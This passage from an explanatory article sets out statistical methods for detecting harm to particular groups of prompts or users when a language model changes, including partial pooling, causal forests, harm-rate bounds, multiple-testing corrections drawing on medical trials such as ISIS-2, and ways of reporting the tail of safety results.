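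In *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, pooled estimates of how much extra reasoning helped a model were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. That stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the pooled estimates are accurate, because a strong pull towards the common mean keeps a group's estimate steady even when that mean is wrong for the group.

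Pooling can also help reveal a real difference. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example with three tasks, one of which has few questions. A bootstrap interval for the difference between two models ran from −5.9 to +1.0 points. Because this range includes zero, it did not detect the real difference. A pooled model with prior information about the tasks reduced the influence of the noisy task.

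Analysts can use cross-validation, which scores each model on how well it predicts results left out of the fitting, to help decide whether to pool effects across tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial with five laboratory tasks, fitted models with separate effects and with pooled effects, and chose a pooled one this way. This is a sensible check, but the score is an average, so a pooled model that predicts 49 tasks well can get the best score even if it is badly wrong about a fiftieth, such as poetry.

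Pooled models also require the analyst to specify which results belong together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) illustrates how this can go wrong with its own first attempt to compare six models.

A developer that suspects a real loss in poetry can keep pooling from hiding it in several ways. The surest is to collect more data. With 16 times as many ratings, the standard error would fall from 4 to 1, and the estimate in the example would move from −2 to −8 if the new data also showed a 10-point loss. The developer could instead pool poetry only with similar tasks. If song lyrics, limericks and greeting-card verses lost 8 points on average, with the same spread of 2, the pooled estimate for poetry would be −8.4. It could also replace the bell curve with a distribution that allows for a few extreme effects. In any case, it should publish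 the unpooled estimate next to the pooled one. A claim that poetry is safe should not rest on a pooled estimate to which poetry's own ratings contributed only 20%.

### Giving every test item its own effect

A group effect can hide differences between individual prompts. Education researchers face the same problem when a teaching program improves answers to some exam questions and not others. Gilbert and colleagues use a model that gives each question, or item, its own effect:

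log-odds of a correct answer = person's ability + item's easiness + (average effect + item's extra effect) × new

The "new" variable is 1 for people who received the program and 0 for everyone else. In a test of a language model, prompts are the items, and users or different models can replace the students. The method partially pools the items' extra effects. It returns an estimate for each item, the standard deviation of the effects across items, and the correlation between an item's easiness and its effect.

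Gilbert and colleagues applied the model to 75 datasets from 48 randomized trials, with 5.8 million answers. In the most extreme dataset, the standard error of the average effect was more than four times as large as in a model that assumed the same effect on every item. The larger standard error takes into account that a different set of items would have given a different average.

Suppose that 20 poetry prompts lose 3 points on average, with a standard error of 1 if those 20 are the only poems of interest, and that the effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 6. The developer can then ask how poetry in general fares, or how badly one new poetry prompt might fare:

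| Question | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average change on these 20 prompts | 1 | −5.0 to −1.0 |
| Average change on all prompts like these | √(1² + 6²/20) = 1.7 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| Change on one new prompt like these | √(1.7² + 6²) = 6.2 | −15.2 to +9.2 |

Running the same 20 prompts more often would narrow only the first interval. The developer needs more prompts to narrow the second much further. The third, a prediction interval, can't be narrowed much because it mostly reflects real differences between prompts. In one of the trials that Gilbert and colleagues reanalyzed, a treatment reduced depression on average, but the prediction interval allowed for some untested symptoms getting worse.

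A reader can use the same formula to check a published claim without seeing the item-level data. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 on a 20-item test. If the standard deviation of the effect across items is above about 0.52, the result is no longer significant for items in general.

Item-level data can also prevent a mistake about who is harmed. Suppose compression lowers the total scores of small models more than those of large ones. This could be because small models are more fragile, or because compression mainly affects easy questions, which large models are able enough to still get right. Total scores look almost the same in both cases, but the pattern of answers to individual questions differs, so a statistical model that lets the effect vary across both models and questions can distinguish them.

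This assumes that the items resemble random draws from a larger pool. That may be reasonable for a sample of real requests, but a benchmark of hand-picked puzzles supports predictions only about similar puzzles. As with tasks, assuming that effects follow a bell curve can understate the harm to one badly affected prompt among many unaffected ones.

### Causal forests and prompt-specific rankings

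A causal forest searches for the groups itself. It starts from a table with one row for each rated answer, listing the version, the rating and traits such as the language, topic and length of the request. It splits the table where the effect of the new version differs most between the two parts, for example by separating requests longer than 200 words from the rest. It then splits each part again, and stops before the parts become too small. The final parts, called leaves, are groups with different estimated effects.

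An algorithm that looks for large differences will find some that are due to chance, and estimates from the same data will exaggerate their size. Honest splitting addresses this exaggeration by using half of the rows to choose a tree's splits and the other half to estimate the effect in each leaf. A forest combines hundreds or thousands of these trees, each grown on a different random subsample. It returns an estimated effect for any combination of the recorded traits, usually with a standard error.

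The method needs random assignment, many ratings and data on the traits along which the effect varies. If nobody recorded whether a request called for rhyme, the forest can detect harm to rhymed verse only through traits correlated with it. Suppose 10,000 ratings include 100 for poems, and each tree draws a random half of the data. Honest splitting uses half of that sample to choose the splits and the other half to estimate effects, so each tree has only about 25 poetry ratings for estimation. The trees may never separate poetry from other short creative requests.

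Averaging the forest's predictions over all the poems can give the wrong estimate of the effect on poetry, even with data from a randomized experiment, as Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. The software tunes its predictions to be accurate overall, not within each group, and its safeguards against overfitting tend to shrink real differences. Adding a group label or collecting more data doesn't necessarily help.

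The developer can remedy this for any group it can name by computing the plain difference in means and comparing it with the forest's average. Persson and colleagues provide a statistical test for the gap and advise correcting only part of it, because correcting all of it tends to overadjust small or noisy groups.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a related method from Frick and colleagues, uses the prompt itself instead of a list of traits. They trained language models on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 130 models. Given a prompt, the system predicts a score for each of the 130, and the difference between two models' scores gives the estimated probability that voters prefer one model's answer to the other's.

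The predictions varied widely by topic. OpenAI's o1-mini was much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story. The larger o1 may have been better than GPT-4o-mini on average, but the two were about equal on some creative tasks.

Frick and colleagues also tested the system by sending each prompt to whichever of 34 models it ranked highest for that prompt. The best version of this router scored 1,389 on Chatbot Arena, against 1,364 for the best single model. The gap was 51 points when each was scored on its own weakest category. This is good evidence that the differences between prompts are real and predictable, and that a single average ranking discards information. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) likewise found that rankings in Chatbot Arena's data differed substantially between categories of prompt. It also warns that on many of the problems people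 vote on, their preferences don't reliably reflect which answer is correct.

A developer could use the same technique to compare a model before and after an intervention by treating the two versions as two models. The developer would still need to check predictions for rare prompts. Frick and colleagues came close to the ranking based on actual votes when they averaged predictions over 100 to 250 prompts in Chinese or in mathematics, but those are large categories. For villanelles, the system would extrapolate from other kinds of poem, much as partial pooling does. Its predictions are best used to decide where to collect more votes.

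### What repeated runs show about a prompt

A developer can estimate the effect on a single prompt by running it through the old and new versions as many times as it likes. If the old version succeeds in 40 of 50 runs and the new one in 30 of 50, the estimated loss is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 37.5. Xu and Wu had fifty answers per question, which made this kind of comparison possible.

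Because answers are random, "harmed" can mean either that the new version has a lower chance of success or that one particular answer failed where the old version's would have succeeded. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses the second meaning and notes that such harm has a positive probability in almost every case, even where the treatment improves the chance of a good outcome. If a prompt succeeds 70% of the time under both versions and the runs are independent, the new version will fail where the old one would have succeeded in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of cases. Rerunning the old version would produce the same rate of harm, so the change in the chance of success is the better measure for judging an intervention.

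### Why the share of users harmed stays unknown

A user normally sees one version at a time, so if someone on the new version is dissatisfied, nobody knows whether they would have been satisfied with the old one. Random assignment shows the average effect on users, but not how many got worse results.

Suppose that 70% of users are satisfied under each version. Both columns of this table fit those results perfectly:

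| Kind of user | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with either version | 70% | 40% |
| Satisfied with the old version only | 0% | 30% |
| Satisfied with the new version only | 0% | 30% |
| Dissatisfied with both | 30% | 0% |

So anywhere from 0% to 30% of users may have gone from satisfied to dissatisfied. In general, if the satisfied shares are p₀ under the old version and p₁ under the new one, the limits are:

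max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that no amount of data from such an experiment can narrow these limits unless the data include facts about the users. The limits also leave the effect on the worst-affected tenth of users almost completely uncertain. If 70% of users are satisfied with each version, that tenth could consist entirely of people who lost a product they liked, or of people who noticed no change.

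Facts about users can considerably narrow the range of possible values for the share harmed. Suppose that half of the users are novelists, whose satisfaction falls from 90% to 60%, and the other half are programmers, whose satisfaction rises from 50% to 80%. The overall rate is still 70% under each version, which on its own is consistent with the change harming nobody. But between 30% and 40% of the novelists must have been harmed, along with between 0% and 20% of the programmers, so the overall share harmed is between 15% and 30%.

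Liang and Wu (2025) prove in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* that dividing users into finer groups never widens the true limits on the share of users harmed. At most four groups, if perfectly chosen, would give the narrowest possible limits. In practice, very fine groups are risky because noise makes the estimated limits too narrow on average. For example, if a change affected nobody and a developer measured 100 equal groups with a standard error of 4 percentage points each, the estimated lower limit would be about 1.6% of users harmed. Liang and Wu therefore choose the groups with one set of data and estimate the limits with another.

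### What happens to the lowest tenth

A developer worried about the worst-off users might compare the lowest tenth of scores before and after a change. Statisticians call the difference between two distributions at the same percentile a quantile effect. Random assignment is enough to estimate this effect, but the estimate is easy to misread.

Suppose eight of ten users have scores between 50 and 75 that don't change. Under the old version, Ana scores 20 and Ben scores 80. Under the new one, Ana scores 80 and Ben scores 30. The score of the lowest tenth, which is one person, rises from 20 to 30 because Ben replaces Ana as the lowest scorer. Ana gained 60 points and Ben lost 50, so the 10-point rise doesn't measure the change for either of them.

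The quantile effect equals the effect on the users who were at that quantile under the old version only if everyone keeps the same rank under the new one. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) describes the two extreme ways of matching outcomes under two treatments, with ranks either fully preserved or fully reversed. When each user sees only one version, the scores can't determine which matching between these extremes is correct. The quantile effect is still useful for comparing how bad the worst experiences are under each version, whoever has them.

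The developer can run both versions on the same prompts and check directly whether the same ones do worst. In Xu and Wu's token counts, for example, the prompts that use the most tokens with GPT-5.6 Sol may not be the ones that used the most with GPT-5.5, and the repeated runs would show whether they are. The developer should identify the prompts that score lowest or use the most tokens in one set of runs, then measure the change in another set. A low score in a single run is partly due to chance, so those prompts tend to score better on a second run even if nothing has changed.

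### Letting each user try both versions

In a crossover design, each user gets both versions in a random order, for example one the first week and the other the second. Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between generous and harsh raters, which makes the estimate of the average effect more precise. It also gives some information about the effect on each individual, which an ordinary randomized test can't provide.

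One user's ratings give only a noisy estimate of how the change affects that user. If someone rates 20 answers from each version and likes about 70% of them, the 95% interval for the difference between versions extends 28 percentage points each way. Partial pooling across many users can still estimate how much the effect varies among them. If the average effect were zero and the users' true effects followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 16% of users would lose more than 10 points.

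Crossover works well for a change that people notice at once and that has no lasting effect, such as a new format for short answers. Switching each person between versions several times helps separate the effect from ordinary changes in mood or workload. Chatbot Arena goes further by showing voters two answers to the same request side by side. This measures which answer they prefer, but not how either model would affect them over a month of use.

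The design fails when the first version affects how people respond to the second. A chat product may store memories from the first week, and users may learn habits that suit one version. Users who dislike the first version may leave before trying the second. It is also the wrong design for lasting harm. Someone who stops taking medication because a flattering model praised the idea won't start the second week in the same state as the first.

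## Searching for harmed groups without inventing them

The methods described so far estimate an effect for a group the developer has already chosen. Often nobody knows which group to suspect, so the developer checks dozens of groups for the worst result. The more groups it checks, the more likely it is to find a loss that isn't real.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose an intervention affects nobody, and a developer estimates its effect in 50 separate groups, with a standard error of 2 points in each. The developer counts a group as harmed if its estimated loss is at least 3.3 points, which chance alone would produce only 5% of the time. Each group has a 95% chance of not being counted as harmed, but the chance that none of the 50 is counted is 0.95^50, or 8%. The developer will find at least one "harmed" group 92% of the time, and will find 2.5 on average.

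The worst of the 50 groups will typically look about 4.5 points worse. In a test of that group alone, chance would produce a loss that large about 1% of the time, so a reader who doesn't know about the other 49 will find it convincing.

It's easy to run 50 tests without noticing, for example by scoring ten kinds of task on five measures. The five measures score the same answers, so the tests aren't independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm is somewhat below the 92% expected from 50 independent tests at the 5% significance level.

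### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

The best-known warning about such searches comes from ISIS-2, a trial in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (1988) reports that 9.4% of patients assigned to aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those assigned to a placebo. Aspirin lowered the odds of vascular death by 23%, far more than chance could explain.

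The researchers then divided the patients by astrological sign. Among those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9%, with a standard error of 13. Among everyone else it appeared to lower them by 28%, with a standard error of 5.

Peto (2011) explains in *Current misconception 3* how this result came about. The analysts calculated the effect for all 12 signs, then pooled the two for which aspirin looked least promising, Gemini and Libra. Those two signs had 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without it, compared with 654 and 869 for the other ten. For Capricorns, aspirin seemed to halve the death rate.

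A test for interaction, the usual way to compare two groups' effects, would not have exposed the mistake. It gives a p-value below 0.01 for these two sets of patients, but that p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the groups before seeing the results. If 12 equal groups have the same true effect and an analyst pools the two worst afterwards, those two will typically differ from the other ten by about 2.1 standard errors, which is enough to be significant.

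Two medically sensible divisions of the ISIS-2 patients produced contrasts about as large as the astrological one. Aspirin seemed not to save lives among diabetics or among people who had already had a heart attack. The researchers didn't believe these results either, and a doctor who did would have withheld a drug that saves lives. Among the patients with a previous heart attack, 38 of 1,454 on aspirin had another in hospital, compared with 66 of 1,483 on the placebo, so it was implausible that the drug did nothing for them. The researchers considered the overall result a better guide for every group, and warned that a lack of evidence of benefit in one subgroup is not good evidence of a lack of benefit.

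### Why the worst result is exaggerated

Each group's estimated loss is its true loss plus noise, so the group with the worst estimate has usually had bad luck as well as any real loss. Suppose a group has truly lost 3 points and the standard error is 2. Its estimated loss will exceed the 3.3-point threshold 44% of the time, and will average 4.8 points when it does. A stricter threshold increases the overestimate. If the developer only believes losses above 6.2 points, the estimates that pass will average 7.0, more than twice the true loss.

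EBCTCG, a collaboration of breast cancer researchers, cites an earlier heart trial, ISIS-1. In that trial, the drug atenolol reduced deaths in the first day or so by 30% overall but by 71% among people born under Leo, the only star sign with a significant result. When the analysts counted deaths over the first week instead, Scorpio was the only sign with a significant result.

The same thing happens in tests of language models. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find codes in 160 sets of linked tables, then looked for question traits associated with a higher or lower error rate. They found six patterns in half of the questions and rechecked them in the other half. The three strongest all shrank, the largest from a gap of 67 percentage points to 48, while the three weakest all grew. Noise would produce this kind of regression, although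 most of the patterns overlap, so they are not six independent examples.

Partial pooling reduces the exaggeration by shrinking extreme estimates. An estimate from new data that wasn't used to choose the group avoids it altogether.

### Writing the list first

Listing the groups and expected harms before anyone sees the results keeps the developer from choosing tests to fit those results. Predicting the direction of each effect rules out half of the results that could otherwise count as a finding, and it forces someone to think about how the intervention works. For example, a developer might predict that rhymed verse will get worse because the watermark raises the odds of words that don't rhyme. The results could prove that prediction wrong, but they couldn't contradict a plan to "examine results by task."

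The ISIS-2 protocol named a comparison by treatment delay as the most important secondary analysis, because animal studies suggested that streptokinase, which dissolves clots, would work best soon after the pain began. The drug lowered the odds of death by 35% in patients who entered the trial within four hours and by 16% in those who entered after five to twelve hours. An overview of six trials found the same general pattern.

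Peto thinks researchers can take one planned subgroup analysis with a predicted direction somewhat more seriously than others, but warns that a protocol with several can still give importantly wrong answers. A long list of subgroups therefore needs the corrections described below, even if the developer specified all of them in advance.

A plan also helps only if people follow it. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 356 plans for studies that pool patients' data from several trials. Although 94% of the plans included subgroup analyses, only 12 plans gave an expected direction for any of them. Of the 166 plans that led to a published report, 32 matched it in the number and choice of subgroup analyses, and for 95 the researchers had dropped at least one planned analysis. A developer should publish its list with a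 date, so that outsiders can check for missing groups.

### Correcting for the number of tests

A sensible first test is whether the effects vary across groups more than noise would explain. For each group, the developer subtracts the overall mean from the group's estimate, divides by the standard error, and squares the result. With 50 groups and no real variation, the sum of these squares averages about 49 and exceeds 66 only 5% of the time.

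This test is good at detecting many moderate differences but worse at detecting one badly harmed group. If a single group has lost 10 points and the standard error is 2, the sum will exceed 66 only about 68% of the time. The test also cannot detect a loss that is the same in every group. A developer should not stop looking for harm just because this test found nothing.

To test groups individually, it has to decide which kind of error to limit:

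- The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. The simplest way to keep it below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests.
- The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the developer flags. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that limiting this rate is much less conservative, which suits exploratory work.

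The usual way to limit the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 5%. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that group and every group above it. Here is an invented example with ten groups:

| Group | p-value | Limit for its rank | Adjusted p-value |
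|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymed poetry | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Korean requests | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| Song lyrics | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| Legal argument | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| Long conversations | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.082 |
| Five other groups | 0.09 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 | 0.15 or more |

Legal argument is the last group within its limit, so the developer flags the first four. Korean requests missed their limit but are still flagged, because two groups further down met theirs. Without correction, the developer would also have flagged long conversations, and with Bonferroni's limit of 0.005 it would have flagged only rhymed poetry.

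The last column lists adjusted p-values, which give the same answer and are easier to report. Using the formula in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the developer multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides the product by the p-value's rank, then replaces the result with the smallest result further down the table if that is lower. It flags groups with an adjusted p-value of at most 0.05. The 5% limit is an average over many such searches, so it doesn't guarantee that all four of these losses are real.

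All of this depends on counting every test. Chandrahas designed the evalci library to correct for all the model comparisons it runs, including those a user might prefer not to report.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real harm harder to find. With 50 groups, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.001, which raises the threshold in the earlier example from 3.3 points to 6.2. The chance of detecting a true 6-point loss falls from 91% to 46%. Changing the correction method recovers only part of the lost power. In simulations with yes-or-no scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a 21% chance of detecting a real effect with Bonferroni and 26% with Benjamini–Hochberg.

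### Shuffling the labels

Groups in real traffic overlap. A request for a Korean love song counts as a Korean request, a song lyric and rhymed verse, so the same bad answers may appear in the results for several groups. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this overlap and can be stricter than necessary. A permutation test does account for it, by creating datasets in which the intervention has no effect and measuring how bad the worst group looks in them.

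If both versions answered the same prompts, the developer randomly swaps the old and new scores within each prompt, recalculates the effect in every group, and records the largest loss, measured in standard errors. The developer repeats this several thousand times. If the worst group's actual loss is larger than 95% of the recorded losses, chance is an unlikely explanation. In a live test, the developer shuffles the version labels among users instead. Xu and Wu used the same idea to check their rule for reliable regressions.

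A test that compares real data with shuffled data can be unreliable if it uses too few shuffles. Repantis and colleagues compared each trait of their test questions with "decoys", copies of the traits with the yes-or-no labels shuffled. They applied the method to data with no real patterns, using the 41 traits they had chosen for LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents. With 100 decoys, the method's first stage found at least one false pattern 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. With 1,000 decoys, the rate fell to about 10%.

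### Confirming a suspect with new data

A developer can search half of its data however it likes, then use the other half to test the groups it finds. Related prompts, and all the requests from one user, should go into the same half, because otherwise a coincidence in the first half may recur in the second. In the simulations with 100 decoys, testing on the second half reduced the rate of false patterns from 23% to 8.5%.

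Splitting a small dataset leaves little statistical power. Repantis and colleagues planted one real pattern in simulated audits of 115 to 160 questions. Their method confirmed it less than 10% of the time when the true difference in error rates was 5 to 15 percentage points, and confirming it about 80% of the time required a difference of at least 36 points. They confirmed no patterns on two public benchmarks, but note that this doesn't rule out moderate differences.

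It is usually better to search all the existing data for groups that look harmed, then collect new data only for those groups. If rhymed poetry looks worse, the developer should write new poetry prompts that fit the same definition and run both versions of the model on them, since rerunning the old prompts would show only whether the model got worse on those prompts. The new test should also be large enough to detect a smaller loss than the first estimate. If the first estimate was a loss of 5 points with a standard error of 2, and the developer plans for a true loss of 3, the new test needs about 2.7 times as many ratings as the first to have 80% power.

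Promising subgroup results in medical trials sometimes disappear when researchers test them again. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) describes ARTIST, a trial that compared two treatments after surgery for stomach cancer. It found no overall difference but a possible benefit of adding radiation for patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. A later trial, ARTIST 2, tested adding radiation in such patients and found no difference. Simulations in *Level of evidence for promising subgroup findings in a negative trial* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and Roes, 2013) also showed that a good result in one subgroup of an otherwise unsuccessful trial is often a false positive, especially if the subgroup is small. The evidence becomes stronger if a new trial repeats the result.

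### Letting software find the groups

A list of groups written in advance can't include one that nobody thought of. Slice-finding methods search for groups on which a model does badly. Early methods combined recorded traits such as language and length, so they miss any group whose defining trait nobody recorded, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out. *BehaviorBox* looks for kinds of text on which two language models perform differently, which is closer to what a developer needs when comparing versions. A search for high error rates alone may find tasks, such as olympiad mathematics, that were just as hard before the intervention.

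Other methods combine software with human judgment. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that groups errors that seem to belong together and sends the most uncertain cases to an annotator. In a test of toxic-comment detection, this method achieved competitive accuracy on several groups with 2–10% of the available labels.

Automatic searches make false alarms much more likely because they check so many groups. Twenty yes-or-no traits define 40 groups by one trait and another 760 by two. Repantis and colleagues confirmed nothing in the samples from the two public benchmarks, yet a program called SliceLine still found groups with high error rates in them. Some of these may be real, but such a search produces only candidates, which need to be tested on new data.

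The developer also has to turn each discovery into a definition that others can apply to new prompts, such as "requests for verse with a fixed rhyme scheme". The developer should then check whether several discoveries have the same cause. Five of the six patterns in the linked-tables test involved questions that needed a long chain of lookups, so Repantis and colleagues treated those five as one problem.

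### Criteria from medicine

Statistical tests can't settle everything about a surprising subgroup. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, reduced 36 published criteria to five questions for randomized trials. They carry over well to language models:

| Question for a medical trial | Version for a language model |
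|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | Did the dated list predict that rhymed poetry would get worse? |
| Does earlier evidence support the difference? | Have similar interventions harmed rhyme in other models? |
| Does a test for interaction make chance unlikely? | Is the loss in rhymed poetry clearly larger than the change elsewhere? |
| Did they test few traits, or correct for the number? | How many groups and measures did the developer try? |
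| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | If "long" means over 20 messages, who chose 20, and when? |

The user then rates the claim's overall credibility as very low (roughly, a probability below 25% that the difference exists), low (25–50%), moderate (50–75%) or high (above 75%). The p-value counts no more than any other answer, so a claim supported only by a tiny p-value may still get a low rating.

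Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-offs for p-values are arbitrary and that attempts to replicate subgroup findings are too rare to show how accurate the ratings are. The instrument assesses whether effects differ, not whether a group is worse off. If an intervention lowers scores on every task by 5 points, the loss on poetry is real but would fail the third question. A developer also can't cite a low rating as evidence that all groups are safe, because the instrument doesn't cover claims that effects are the same.

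Sherry and colleagues applied the instrument to 379 large cancer trials that reported subgroup analyses. The trials tested 4,148 subgroup effects, and only one trial corrected for the number of tests. Of the 101 differences that researchers claimed, 94 had low or very low credibility, seven had moderate credibility and none had high.

### The dispute over correcting tests for harm

People who distrust unplanned subgroup findings worry about motive as well as chance. The cancer trials that missed their main goal tested about two more subgroup effects on average than those that met it, and had more than four times the odds of claiming a subgroup difference without a test for interaction. A vendor whose new model is worse on average has the same reason to look for a group that improved. A critic of watermarks who searches 50 groups will almost certainly find one that seems to have suffered.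 If both can choose their groups after seeing the results, each can find support in the same data.

The opposing concern is that strict correction protects the product rather than the people it harms. In the example with 50 groups, the Bonferroni correction halves the chance of detecting a real 6-point loss, and the developer can lower that chance further by adding irrelevant groups. Peto himself says that standard subgroup analyses are so insensitive that they may well miss important differences. A false alarm may cost a developer a few thousand dollars in expert ratings, whereas a missed harm could leave people getting bad medical advice for months.

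Some subgroup harms also have a plausible mechanism, unlike the star-sign result in ISIS-2. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* warns that a cancer drug aimed at one molecular target may be useless, or even speed up growth, in tumors with certain traits. *Fool's gold, lost treasures, and the randomized clinical trial* argues that a trial in unselected patients risks the wrong conclusion unless most of those patients have the drug's target. Interventions on language models seem closer to these drugs than to aspirin in ISIS-2. The ISIS-2 researchers trusted the overall result partly because they expected aspirin to work in the same direction for nearly everyone, but there is no reason to expect that of an intervention that can favor a non-rhyming word in a couplet but barely changes a sum.

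This is a good argument for taking weak signals seriously when there is a mechanism behind them. But it doesn't make the signals more accurate, and a developer that treated each one as proven would spend most of its time fixing problems that don't exist.

### One threshold for investigating, another for concluding

Much of the disagreement comes from using one threshold for two decisions. A developer can use a lenient threshold to decide which groups to investigate and a strict one to decide which losses to call real.

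In the earlier example of 50 groups, where one has truly lost 6 points, a single round of tests strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% detects the loss 46% of the time. The developer could instead flag every group that seems to have lost at least 3.3 points and investigate further. The harmed group is flagged 91% of the time, usually along with two or three unaffected ones. With four flagged groups, the developer can collect as many new ratings for each as it had before and test each group on those ratings at the 1.25% level, which still keeps the chance of any false conclusion below 5%. Over both stages, this detects the loss about 71% of the time with only 8% more ratings. If the developer doubles the number of new ratings, it detects the loss about 89% of the time.

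The first threshold can be lower still for groups where a mechanism gives reason to expect harm or where mistakes are dangerous. If missing a harm would be 100 times as bad as the effort of investigating it, investigating is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. For some groups, such as people in a mental health crisis, collecting enough new data could take months. Meanwhile, the developer can take an easily reversed step, such as returning those conversations to the old version, without announcing that the new one is harmful.

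Declaring a group safe needs a strict threshold too. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use different guarantees for flagging groups and for certifying them, because they consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate. They tested COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, on 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups in which people who didn't reoffend were too often rated high-risk, and allowed 10% of the flags to be false on average. For certificates, they use confidence bounds that all hold at once with 95% probability.

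The difference matters to a developer that tests 50 groups and publishes a list of those that pass a non-inferiority test. If every group had lost exactly the largest tolerable amount, testing each at 5% would wrongly certify at least one of them 92% of the time, so the list needs a stricter threshold for each test. A claim that all 50 groups are safe can keep the 5% threshold, because every group has to pass. A finding of "no significant harm after correction" supports neither the list nor the claim about all 50, because correction makes harm harder to detect and a developer could produce that finding by testing more groups.

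Using two thresholds doesn't settle how much weight a missed harm should get relative to a false alarm. As with the margin in a non-inferiority test, the developer shouldn't decide this alone, because it pays for the investigations while users suffer most of the consequences of a missed harm.

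## Reporting the spread of results in a safety evaluation

If a developer publishes only a mean, readers learn little about harm, even if each group was tested carefully. *WHBench* (2026), a test of advice on women's health, scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 67.1% and GPT-5.4 at 66.8%, with almost identical confidence intervals. But 27.0% of Claude's answers recommended something unsafe or left out something essential for safety, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's.

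### Several summaries of the same scores

Suppose a developer tests an intervention on 20 health questions. Each version of the model answers every question 50 times, and a grader marks each answer as safe or unsafe:

| Prompts | Safe answers out of 50, old version | Safe answers out of 50, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday questions | 46 each | 50 each |
| 8 questions about medicines | 45 each | 45 each |
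| 1 question about an eating disorder | 40 | 24 |
| 1 question about an overdose | 40 | 16 |
| All 20 | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |

Both versions are safe 90% of the time, but other summaries of the same answers disagree about which version is safer:

| Summary | How to calculate it | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Safe answers divided by all answers | 90% | 90% |
| 10th percentile | Safe share for the second-lowest of the 20 prompts | 80% | 48% |
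| Mean of the worst tenth | Average safe share for the two lowest prompts | 80% | 40% |
| Worst-of-5 | Probability that five answers to one prompt are all safe, averaged over prompts | 60% | 74% |
| Reliable changes | Share of prompts with a significant change of at least 20 points | | 0% better, 10% worse |

Worst-of-5 scoring takes the worst of five answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. It makes the new version look much safer because more reliable answers to ten prompts outweigh newly dangerous answers to two others.

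The 10th percentile shows the problem but not its full size. It would still be 48% if the new version never answered the overdose question safely. If only that question had got worse, the 10th percentile would have stayed at 80%, because it doesn't depend on how low the lowest-scoring prompt falls.

The mean of the worst tenth, also called a tail average, includes the lowest-scoring prompt but doesn't reflect losses outside that tenth. If the share of safe answers about medicines had also fallen from 90% to 80%, the tail average would still be 40%.

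Counting reliable changes instead misses changes smaller than the threshold, however many prompts they affect. The ten everyday questions each improved by 8 points, below the 20-point threshold, so they count as unchanged. An 8-point loss on every prompt would also count as no change.

Reporting the effect for each group of prompts shows where the harm is. On the two prompts about eating disorders and overdoses, the share of safe answers fell by 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 28 to 52. That interval applies only to those two prompts, so a report should give the number of prompts in each group as well as the number of answers.

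The largest drop in any group's score is more informative than the lowest group score, if the developer names the group and gives its sample size and an interval that allows for the number of groups tested. If olympiad mathematics has the lowest score, at 30 out of 100, poetry could fall from 80 to 31 without changing the published minimum. The lowest group may also just be the hardest one, or a small one that scored low by chance, and a developer can raise the minimum by merging that group with a higher-scoring one.

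### Counting users as well as requests

Now suppose that 20 people each send one of these questions ten times in a month, in different wordings:

| | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that get an unsafe answer | 10% | 10% |
| Users who get at least one unsafe answer | 63% | 36% |
| Users who get at least five | 0.4% | 8% |

The new version is at least as safe as the old one by the first two measures, but the third shows that a few people now get unsafe answers repeatedly. A developer should therefore report at least one measure of repeated failure.

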